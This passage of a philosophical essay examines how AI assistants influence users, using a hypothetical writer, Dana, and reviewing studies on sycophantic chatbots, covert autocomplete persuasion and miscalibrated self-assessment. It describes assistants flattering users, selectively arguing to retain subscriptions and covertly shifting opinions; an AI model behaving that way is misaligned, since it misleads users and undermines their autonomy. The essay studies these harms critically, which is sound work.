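It also matters whether Dana's consent removes the objection or only outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is with a player who misdirects an opponent in a game. On one common view, the lives at stake outweigh the wrong of manipulating the terrorist, so the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work. The player does nothing wrong by misdirecting the opponent. Dana's messages seem closer to the game, so the assistant needn't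 keep looking for an argument that would get her to her desk.

### What her consent has to cover

Dana has to know what kind of method the assistant will use, as Aylsworth's example of Ricardo shows. Ricardo tells a news site that he wants to read a wider range of views, but he sticks to a few partisan outlets. The site then shows him ads that subtly suggest reading more widely will make him sexier, and he starts to do it. Aylsworth thinks Ricardo might accept this if he found out, but concedes that he might want the broader reading and still reject the tactic. Similarly, a message that made Dana feel guilty about missing a day would also work on her mood, but she asked for cheerful ones. She doesn't need to approve each sentence in advance, and doing so would probably spoil the effect.

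Her consent also has to cover the aim. Aylsworth says he would accept streak notifications from an exercise app, because he set the goal himself and could endorse the way they promote it. He adds that this isn't enough to make his desire to exercise autonomous, since the desire might come from an unrealistic body image he has absorbed against his will. If Dana wants to write every day only because the assistant once told her that all serious writers do, the origin of her request is doubtful too. And if the company starts using the eight o'clock message to get her to open the app more often, it is pursuing an aim she never agreed to.

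A request that Dana makes during a bad week in March is weak evidence of what she wants in November, when the habit may no longer need any help. A sensible default would be to stop the messages after, say, two months unless she asks for more. Her silence is also weak evidence that she still agrees, because people often leave on notifications they no longer want.

Dana also needs to be able to leave the arrangement. The philosopher David Enoch explains the importance of consent by the value of autonomy, which he connects with how much control a person has over her life. He expects this explanation to help show when consent doesn't matter. If he is right, Dana's consent should count for less when it sets up an arrangement she can't leave, because it then reduces the control that made her consent important.

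However, she will most want to stop the messages on the mornings when she most needs them. She could agree beforehand that the assistant may send one more message after she tells it to stop. Much more than that would be enforcement. Little is lost if it stops at once, since she can restart the messages whenever she likes.

The company could also undermine Dana's consent by keeping facts from her. Dougherty argues in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* that consent to sex is invalid if it depends on a lie that conceals a deal-breaker. According to Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, many people instead think that whether consent is valid depends on the kind of deception. On their view, lying about which pets one likes leaves consent intact, but impersonating someone's partner doesn't. Far less is at stake in a morning message, but a second, commercial purpose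 would plausibly undermine Dana's consent on either view if she would have refused had she known about it, because it changes what she is agreeing to.

After two months of cheerful messages, Dana may feel that her pages are getting better. She agreed to let the assistant lift her mood, and it did, but even full consent is no evidence that her openings have improved. She would have to reread the pages to find out. Her consent can excuse the assistant's influence on her motivation without supporting the higher opinion of her writing that comes with the better mood. An assistant can reduce this problem by encouraging her to start writing but not praising what she has written.

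### Influence that people would accept anyway

People also accept a good deal of non-rational influence that they never ask for. The philosopher Sarah Buss uses this in a 2005 paper to argue that the duty not to manipulate or deceive others has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulators don't undermine a person's autonomy, because they don't take away her ability to choose and usually depend on her making a choice. She also argues that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, so it is false that an autonomous person would rationally reject it. Her main example is courtship, which often involves manipulation and may even require it.

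*Autonomy and online manipulation* takes a similar position on social media algorithms and smartwatches. It argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers shouldn't treat online manipulation as proof that people have lost their autonomy.

Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, answer the first part of Buss's argument. They take her to assume that a person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in the circumstances, which even a deceived person can do. In their counterexample, scientists have put a man's brain in a vat. He thinks he is choosing pancakes for breakfast, and the choice seems perfectly justified to him, but there are no pancakes and he has no mouth. Martin and Strudler conclude that the deeper a person's factual error about a choice, the less the choice expresses her autonomy.

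They make exceptions for errors that are the person's own fault and for reasonable gambles. Columbus falsely believed he might reach India by sailing west, but he knew he could be wrong, so he still chose autonomously. Dana in version B took the praise as an answer to her question. She wasn't gambling, and it is hard to blame her for the mistake. The encyclopedia's entry gives a milder reply that also fits her case. False beliefs can leave a person's values and reasoning intact and still make her less able to achieve what she values.

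The second part of Buss's argument is easier to agree with. Her critics can say that manipulation an autonomous person would accept isn't wrongful. Christman's test already allows for this, as does the table cell with the cheerful messages.

But whether someone would accept an influence is a much looser standard than whether she did, and an assistant could easily misuse the looser one. Martin and Strudler's airport case suggests a limit. A soldier is coming home from Iraq and asks you to get her husband to the airport without telling him why, so you invent a story. They think you don't violate his autonomy, because you act for his sake, you aren't correcting a defect in him, and the pleasure of the surprise depends on the deception. An assistant that secretly manipulated Dana's mood to get her writing would fail the last condition, because her messages work well when she knows about them,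 so it could have asked her.

The encyclopedia also uses the case of Tonya and Irving to challenge the idea that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Irving's tactic helps Tonya stick to her own decision to leave an abusive partner, so it seems to support her autonomy. If undermining autonomy is the only thing wrong with manipulation, it is hard to see why an honest method would have been better.

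Defenders of the autonomy explanation can accept that the tactic isn't wrong in any respect. A more plausible reply, according to the encyclopedia, is that Irving briefly undermines Tonya's autonomy but strengthens it overall. The temporary loss explains why he should have preferred an honest method, and the overall gain explains why he did nothing wrong on balance. Renzo says that manipulating someone towards her own goal still imposes an end on her, because it doesn't leave her free to choose whether and how to pursue it. His explanation doesn't depend on weighing gains against losses.

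Renzo's complaint would be much weaker if Tonya had told Irving beforehand to use any trick he liked. She would then have chosen the goal and, roughly, the means. Without such a request, Irving has to decide which of her conflicting wishes is really hers. A close friend may know this, but an assistant that knows a user only from what she types is much less able to judge, especially if it hears from her mostly when she is upset.

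### Sound arguments with a commercial purpose

When Dana learns why the assistant gave her those three arguments, she feels alienated from her decision to keep the subscription. Whether she has found a fault in her reasons depends on what the assistant left out.

Suppose she had thought there was a 40 percent chance of some strong reason to cancel that she hadn't noticed, such as a cheaper plan. An honest adviser would mention such a reason nine times out of ten. If she takes the assistant for an honest adviser and it mentions none, the probability that there is one falls to

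(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.06.

But an assistant that wants to keep her subscribed would never mention it, so she learns nothing from its silence, and the probability stays at 0.4. When she learns of the motive, she should go from fairly sure that she has heard everything to quite unsure, even though she has found no mistake in the three arguments.

It makes sense for her to look for what is missing. If she finds a cheaper plan, her reasons were incomplete, and the case belongs with version C, where the figures are true but one-sided. It then also fails the first test, or at least the part about knowing how the assistant selected its evidence. If she searches properly and finds nothing, any fault is in the motive alone. Only this version belongs in the mixed cell, so that cell contains fewer cases than it appears to.

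In that version she has no reason to give up her belief that the subscription is worth the money, because the same three arguments would have supported it equally well if she had read them in a magazine. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses a parallel example of Mele's about moral responsibility. Carl has resolved not to eat snacks for six months, but he occasionally gives in to urges he could resist. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge arose normally or a manipulator caused it by flashing subliminal messages at him. Carl might still have a complaint against the manipulator, and Dana might have one against the company.

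Martin and Strudler give another example that helps separate Dana's complaint from her belief. A woman who hates dogs secretly implants desires in her husband that lead him to give away his beloved schnauzer wholeheartedly. If he finds out, he will probably feel alienated from those desires, but they fit his other desires so well that it is unclear how he should respond. The man in the vat doesn't have this difficulty, because he can't go on choosing pancakes once he knows there aren't any. Dana is better off than either man because the facts still support her choice and she can judge it by her old values.

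Her alienation is not a mistake either. Martin and Strudler point out that when we trust someone about what is true, we partly hand over control of our decisions to them. Dana checked the three arguments herself, but she trusted the assistant to tell her if there was anything on the other side. If there had been, it would have betrayed that trust, and she was lucky that there wasn't. She should therefore trust it less about its own subscription, and probably about anything else in which the company has an interest.

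Aylsworth thinks most consumers wouldn't accept profit as a good reason for manipulating their desires, which explains Dana's reaction well. He also remarks in passing that nobody takes issue with advertising that works by rational persuasion, but that is too hasty if Gorin is right that people can manipulate with sound arguments. Patricia Greenspan offers a different diagnosis. According to the encyclopedia, she holds that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship, which vary from one relationship to another. We expect a salesman to choose his arguments for their effect, but Dana had been treating the assistant as an adviser, and nobody had told her that it acted as a salesman whenever she mentioned cancelling.

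She may still cancel, perhaps because she doesn't want to pay a company that treats its customers this way. That would be a new reason for leaving, and she could still think the subscription is good value.

### Three ways of combining the tests

One could require an influence to pass both tests, require it to pass at least one, or use the first test by default and make an exception where the user has given informed consent of the kind described above. The table applies these rules to the four cases and a fifth, in which Dana thinks of reports as a chore and wouldn't mind that the praise in version B was empty.

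| Case | Require both | Either is enough | First test, except with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated comparison | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Cheerful messages she asked for | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Sound arguments for subscribing, with nothing important left out | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Empty praise she would disown | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Empty praise she wouldn't mind | Reject | Accept | Reject |

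Requiring both tests gives users the most protection, but it also blocks messages that Dana wants. Less obviously, it lets a user's discomfort count against honest evidence. On a bad day, for example, Dana might disown her approval even after version A. An assistant that followed this rule strictly would have to predict which users would dislike where candid feedback led them, and it might soften the feedback for those users, even though the rule rejects flattery.

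If passing either test is enough, Dana can have her messages, but so can everyone who never asked for them and wouldn't object. The rule therefore permits empty praise for any user who doesn't mind it. It also gives companies a reason to make users less likely to mind, which is a serious fault when the assistant can shape the standards users apply when they reflect.

The rule with an exception for consent gives the same verdicts as the permissive rule on the four original cases. The two rules differ on the praise that Dana wouldn't mind, because not minding an influence isn't the same as having agreed to it. The rule with the consent exception seems to be the best of the three for assistants, provided the assistant doesn't prompt the user to make the request.

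It has drawbacks too. It allows the arguments for staying subscribed, so Dana's complaint about the company's motive has to rest on some other rule, perhaps that an assistant must say when it is selling something. It also rules out some influences that seem fine. Gorin's patient never consented to the framing, Tonya never asked Irving for help, and the husband at the airport couldn't have agreed to the surprise without spoiling it.

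One could add exceptions for these cases, but the assistant would then have to judge when a user is too ill to weigh reasons, or which of her wishes she would stand by. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may be able to judge this, but an assistant with millions of users that misjudged even one in a hundred would manipulate tens of thousands of people who were thinking clearly.

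## Praise, agreement and fluent help as influences on self-assessment

Dana is invented, but researchers have measured how assistants change what real users think of themselves. An assistant can raise a user's opinion of herself, or of her reliance on it, in at least three ways. It can praise her work, agree with something she already believes (for instance, that her manager's criticism was unfair), or help so smoothly that she credits herself with the result.

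An assistant's praise, agreement and help can each look to a user like evidence about her own work, conclusions or abilities. Praise is sound evidence that her work is good if it comes from a competent reader who also criticizes bad work. Agreement supports her conclusion if the other person reached it before hearing hers, and a good report shows that she writes well if she wrote it herself. With an assistant, any of these conditions can fail without her noticing.

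### Praise

When the assistant tells Dana that her reports are excellent, she treats this as testimony from a reader who has seen many reports. As in version B, the praise is evidence of her reports' quality only if the assistant would have said something different about worse ones.

Asking repeatedly can make the error larger. Suppose Dana again starts with a probability of 0.3 that she has improved. She assumes that the assistant gives good news to 90 percent of users who have improved and to 30 percent of those who haven't, so each piece of good news triples her odds. Her odds start at 3 to 7, and after good news three months in a row they are 81 to 7, a probability of about 0.92. If the assistant gives everyone good news, her probability should still be 0.3. Her arithmetic was correct, but she misjudged the assistant's policy. She also treated three answers from one source as if they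 came from three independent sources.

United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a more elaborate model of this kind, in which the user is an "ideal Bayesian" who updates her beliefs perfectly on new evidence. She proposes a hunch, the AI affirms it, and she returns with a bolder version, which the AI affirms too. Even this user can spiral into delusion. Dana might go from thinking that her openings are better to thinking she could write the annual report alone.

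Real assistants probably don't praise everything equally. But Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which models gave more favourable feedback when users said the work was their own. If praise depends on both the quality of a page and whose page it is, it carries some information about quality, though less than Dana thinks. She could check whether authorship affects the praise she gets by submitting one of her own reports as a colleague's.

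There is little direct evidence that an assistant's praise changes how people judge a particular skill of their own. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) warns that repeated praise can lead to unrealistic self-assessment, but this is a theoretical claim, not a measured result. The closest experiments are about politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three, covering 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, chatbots instructed to validate users left them with more extreme and more certain political beliefs than control conditions did. People who talked to these chatbots also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

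It is odd that a chat about politics makes people think they are more empathetic. Perhaps they took agreement as a compliment, since most people think it takes some intelligence to hold the right opinions. The result calls for some caution, because the work was still an unreviewed preprint when PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reported it. People can also be vaguer about broad traits like intelligence than about whether their last six openings were any good.

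### Agreement

The most detailed evidence on agreement concerns how people judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, even though the community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong.

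The team then ran three experiments on people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict adapted from such a post and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an AI. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things. The last two columns show how much higher or lower the average rating was in the group whose side the AI took than in the other group.

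| Setting | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about those conflicts than any reply could tell them. But one point on a seven-point scale is still a large effect for one conversation. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of participants who had heard disagreement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had heard agreement.

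Agreement is good evidence when the other person has reached the same view independently. An assistant that has heard only Dana's account of a quarrel with her manager isn't independent, even if it is trying to be fair, because she chose what to tell it. A good adviser would correct for this by asking what the manager might say. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their perspective. This resembles version C, in which the assistant left out the figures that pointed the other way.

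The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral comparison. According to the preprint, also called *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers told one live-chat model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The one-point difference is therefore between people whose assistant defended them and people whose assistant condemned them. The researchers chose this design because participants often took neutral replies as agreement, but it means we can't tell how much of the difference came from each model. Nobody knew who had really been at fault in the live chats either, so the disapproving model may have made some people blame themselves too much.

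Naveed and Fain found less of an effect in a smaller experiment with a newer model. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, though with about fifty people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But people who talked to the version that put accuracy first were more likely to become less confident than those who talked to the ordinary version. Perhaps agreement often works by sparing people doubts they would otherwise have had, which would fit both studies.

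### Help that feels like skill

An assistant can also raise Dana's opinion of her writing without commenting on it. With its help, she has just finished a good report in an hour with little effort. When she wrote alone, that ease would have been a fair sign that she was getting better, so she can easily forget that the assistant contributed to it.

Suppose that, working alone, she would produce a good report 80 percent of the time if she had improved and 40 percent of the time if she hadn't. One good report would then raise the probability that she has improved from 0.3 to

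(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46.

With the assistant's help, she might produce a good report 95 percent of the time if she had improved and 90 percent of the time if she hadn't. The same good report would then raise the probability only to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The better the assistant is at rescuing weak drafts, the less Dana can learn about herself from the finished report.

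In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied how well 246 people judged their own performance when they used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments with about 500 participants in all, half of whom used AI. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments. According to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, a secondary account, the AI users scored higher than people working alone but were worse at judging how well they had done. They typically guessed that they had solved about 17 of the 20 problems correctly, when they had solved about 13.

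The promise of extra pay makes it unlikely that participants were just boasting. Aalto University reports that most of them rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, which may be a better explanation. Someone who reads one confident answer and moves on has little chance to find out that the problem was hard.

But the participants misjudged a score they had produced together with ChatGPT, so a person who guesses 17 may be overrating ChatGPT and not herself. Dana could overrate her report, or she could judge it correctly but wrongly credit herself with its quality. The experiment is evidence of the first mistake. To detect the second, researchers would have to ask people how well they would do alone and then test them alone. But the first mistake is enough to mislead Dana about whether relying on the assistant is good for her, because she will think the reports she gets with its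 help are better than they are.

Research on learning suggests how the second mistake could come about. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check themselves, especially if they are novices. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that fluency feels like understanding, so students give high ratings to features that spare them useful effort. It also cites a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, in which the weakest quarter of students thought, on average, that they were at the 62nd percentile. That study predates AI assistants, so if a user overrates herself, the assistant isn't necessarily the cause.

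*Knowing About Knowing* (Gaole He, 2023) reports an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI system's advice. If the assistant convinces Dana that she writes beautifully, she may start to ignore its corrections, including the good ones, whereas convincing her that she is clever to use it will probably make her use it more. A company that wanted to keep her subscribed would therefore gain more by praising her use of the tool than her prose.

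### How users rate flattering replies

In the conflict experiments, people whose side the AI took rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, they also rated their trust in the model 8 or 9 percent higher, depending on the kind of trust, and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

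Naveed and Fain found that neither of their two sycophantic versions earned significantly higher ratings for respect, trust or satisfaction than the ordinary model, and only the version that put accuracy first was rated lower. Users may therefore penalize disagreement without rewarding extra flattery. However, the ordinary model was already very agreeable. On one benchmark it agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the ordinary model was right 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent for the version that put accuracy first.

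In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to assess 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to make value judgments or take actions that aren't true to her own values. The most common severe risk was that of distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations. It usually arose through sycophantic validation, and outright invention of facts was rare. The distortions often concerned other people's thoughts, but the user's own identity and abilities were also common subjects.

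The team analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than the average, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. Where the harm seemed to have happened already, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values, or had made value judgments that weren't really theirs, gave much lower ones. Some people regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

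That remark is very close to what Christman means by alienation. It seems low ratings can show that a user has disowned something, but not that she has come to believe something false. This fits the earlier point that a person needn't feel alienated from a pleasant but unfounded belief. But part of the pattern comes from the method, because the classifiers often recognized distorted actions by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. A user who regretted her message but never went back to tell Claude wouldn't appear in the figures.

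The ratings have other limits. Each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, although the findings aren't especially flattering to the company.

Training on such ratings might make an assistant more flattering, and Sharma and colleagues tested one step in that process. Developers often use a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer, to decide what to reward in training. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked without the model, so it did little to discourage the problem. Anthropic had trained this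 model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, so a model trained on approval alone might do worse.

### Whether the flattered user stopped reasoning

High ratings for flattering replies show that people can approve of inaccurate replies, but not that the flattery bypassed their reason. A user who believes a flattering assistant may be deferring to a source that seems competent and fair, in which case she has reasoned correctly from misleading testimony.

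A few clues in the conflict experiments suggest, on balance, that the replies worked through people's reasoning. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave half of the replies the warm, informal tone of a close friend, which had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right. If the replies worked mainly by making people feel good, we would expect warmer ones to have more effect. In the experiment with human and AI labels, sycophancy had more effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. We would expect this if people were weighing testimony, although some may have called the adviser objective because it agreed with them.

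The labels are harder to interpret. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their judgment of themselves just as much. If they were weighing the replies only as testimony, they should presumably have been moved less by a source they trusted less. They may also have been weighing the arguments in the replies, which are equally good or bad whoever wrote them. Or perhaps they thought the AI was less kind but more impartial, and these effects cancelled out. Separating these explanations would take experiments that isolate what caused the change.

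Even if all these users reasoned well, the influence on them could fail the first test. A participant in the live chat couldn't know that the researchers had told the model in advance to take her side. Dana is in a similar position with praise, except that the developer may not have planned the praise.

Fluent help is harder to judge by the first test, because nobody has told Dana anything. She might weigh how easy the report was to write when she assesses her own ability, or that ease might raise her confidence without her thinking about it. The assistant hasn't misled her in any ordinary sense, and she can check her self-assessment more easily than with praise, by writing one report without the assistant. Still, it seems reasonable to expect an assistant that has rewritten half a report not to praise the structure as hers.

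The live-chat experiment unintentionally came close to running Christman's test. At the end, the researchers told every participant whether their model had been set up to agree or disagree, and that its stance wasn't a real judgment of them. This told participants something they hadn't known about how they had formed their opinion. But the researchers didn't ask them again who was in the right, which would have shown how many wanted to take their answer back.

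### Encouragement that is accurate

Some people underrate their work, and a favourable reply can be true. A rise in a user's self-assessment is therefore not always inflation, as when an assistant correctly tells a good writer who doubts her ability that she is good.

The experiments described here provide little evidence about encouragement that depends on the quality of the work, because they compare flattery only with criticism or with an ordinary assistant. The closest is Naveed and Fain's second experiment, in which 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then got feedback at least twice and revised their drafts. The mildly sycophantic version of the assistant acknowledged people's perspective first and criticized gently, but it could still point out mistakes. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality between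 versions, as rated by an AI grader that wasn't told which version each writer had used. So there is no sign that gentle feedback harmed the writing, although a well-revised email doesn't show that its writer has an accurate idea of how well she writes.

The experiment on tone is also mildly encouraging. If warmth has little effect on what people conclude about themselves, an assistant can be kind while telling Dana that two recent drafts are weak.

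Support also has some value of its own. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional and self-esteem support, but it also made interacting with other people feel harder and less satisfying. If talking to colleagues comes to feel like more effort, Dana is less likely to ask the one who could tell her which of her drafts are good.

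How much encouragement is appropriate also depends on what the assistant is for. In 2026 *Science* printed *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng about the conflict experiments. In their response, the researchers accept that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play, and that users often expect one system to be an adviser, an editor and an assistant at once. It is fine for a friend to take Dana's side after a bad day, but she asked whether she had improved, which is a question for an editor.

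An assistant can sometimes correct undue self-doubt without reading any drafts. Suppose that 60 percent of people who have used an assistant as Dana has become better writers, but she puts her own chance at 30 percent because she doesn't know how other users fare. If the assistant gives her the figure and its source, she has a good reason to move her estimate towards 60 percent. Warm praise for everyone might raise these users' average estimate to the same level and leave them no worse calibrated, but Dana couldn't tell that praise from flattery. She can look up the figure and see that it isn't specific to her. To justify an estimate much above 60 percent, she needs somebody to read her drafts.

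## Finding out whether reasons did the work

Suppose Dana thinks better of her writing than she did in the spring. When a colleague asks why, she says the assistant convinced her with some good points. If that is what happened, the influence engaged her reason on most readings of the first test. But psychologists have had doubts for about fifty years about asking people how an influence worked, even though it is the obvious way to find out.

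### What people can report about their reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson set out the best-known version of these doubts in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected them. In another study, people who had memorized the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

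Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they chose something, people work out a plausible reason for such a choice and report it. The main evidence is that outsiders who only read about a situation guess much the same causes as the people who were in it. If people could observe their own mental processes, they should do better than outsiders. On this view, people are often right about their reasons, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one.

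Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they feel and what they are thinking about, so Dana can tell us that she had her drafts in mind. The stocking study is also a little unfair to the shoppers, because the effect of position shows up only across many people, and each shopper saw one arrangement and couldn't know what she would have picked from another. But Dana has the same problem, since she got one reply and can't know how other replies would have affected her.

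In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and the researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. When people missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had really chosen wasn't wearing any. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices.

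People can also miss swaps of opinions more serious than their judgments of strangers' faces. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of people's answers to moral questions, and 69 percent accepted at least one of two reversed answers as their own. Strandberg and colleagues did something similar with political opinions in 2018. A week later, people's attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger if the researchers had asked them for supporting arguments. So when the colleague asks Dana to defend her reliance on the assistant, her answer could strengthen her opinion without revealing where that opinion came from.

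People may still have had good reasons for their original choices, but they can also give fluent, sincere reasons for an attitude that those reasons didn't produce.

### Writing suggestions that users don't notice

AI writing assistants are a good place to look for unnoticed influence, because people don't expect autocomplete to try to persuade them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others saw suggestions for continuing their post from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted people's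 views about as far in the other direction.

Only 10 percent of people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. Between a fifth and a third of users said that it had inspired or changed their argument. The assistant also slightly affected what people later recalled having thought before the task.

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that users were often unaware of the influence. That is probably right about the posts, which changed a lot, but less certain about the opinions. If the assistant changed the survey answers of roughly one person in ten, most people who denied that it changed their minds may have been correct. To test whether such denials are wrong, one would have to check whether the opinions of people who deny the influence shifted as much as the opinions of those who admit it.

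*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two newer experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. In one, people wrote about standardized testing with an assistant that favoured it, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point higher on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. In the other, the researchers had measured people's opinions weeks beforehand on topics such as the death penalty, so they could track how each person's views changed. Most users again thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

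Warning some users about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it straight afterwards. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped".

We can't easily tell whether these users were weighing reasons. One group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less than those of people who wrote with its suggestions, so the content of the arguments doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. But people may read a suggestion more closely when it appears in the middle of their own sentence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't show whether people adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's points easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) adds that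 people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating the ideas it offers. They are still thinking, but the assistant's suggestions determine what they think about, much as the leading questions did in version D.

So when Dana says "I was convinced by the arguments", she tells us that she has arguments in mind and will defend them. Her colleague can ask which ones and compare them with her drafts. If they are good, her opinion is well supported now, whatever first caused it. If she can't name any, something else may have changed her mind, although people also forget arguments that did convince them. But her statement hardly helps us decide whether the arguments or the praise changed her mind, because she would very likely say the same either way.

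### Changing one ingredient at a time

An outside researcher can do what Dana can't. He can give many similar people slightly different replies and see which differences matter.

The most direct experiment is to remove the arguments and any other facts about the person's writing from the reply, while keeping its warmth, confidence and length the same. This tests whether influence requires considerations for the person to weigh, which is the core of the definition of reason-engaging influence. If opinions rise just as far without the arguments, the arguments weren't necessary. People might still be reasoning, because some will treat a confident answer as testimony from a competent reader. The arguments might also have had an effect in the original reply, since arguments and warmth might each be enough to change people's opinions.

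Another test is to keep the arguments and remove the tone. This suits the looser reading, on which an influence bypasses reason if something other than a reason makes the difference. If a warm version changes people's views more than a plain version with the same content, the extra change looks non-rational. But tone can carry information, as when an editor sounds hesitant about a draft because she has doubts about it. Tone can also affect whether people take in the arguments, since a reader who skims a dull reply may miss some that would have convinced her.

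Replacing sound arguments with unsound ones tests whether people's rational capacities are working well, which was Gorin's question about subversion. Someone who responds to the quality of reasons should be less persuaded by bad ones. However, an argument can be unsound because of a bad inference or a false premise. People might be able to spot a bad inference, such as from longer sentences to a better structure, but the experiments on deceptive explanations suggested that they can't spot an invented statistic by thinking harder. Being taken in by one therefore doesn't show that their reasoning failed.

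The obvious way to test version C is to show Dana the omitted figures and see whether her judgment changes. This measures the part of scrutability that concerns selection. A large change suggests that the omission mattered to her conclusion, but the disclosure is a new influence with its own tone and selection, and it may push her too far. If her judgment doesn't change, the figures may have been unimportant, or she may be reluctant to contradict what she said ten minutes ago. The researcher therefore needs some idea of how much the figures should change her judgment.

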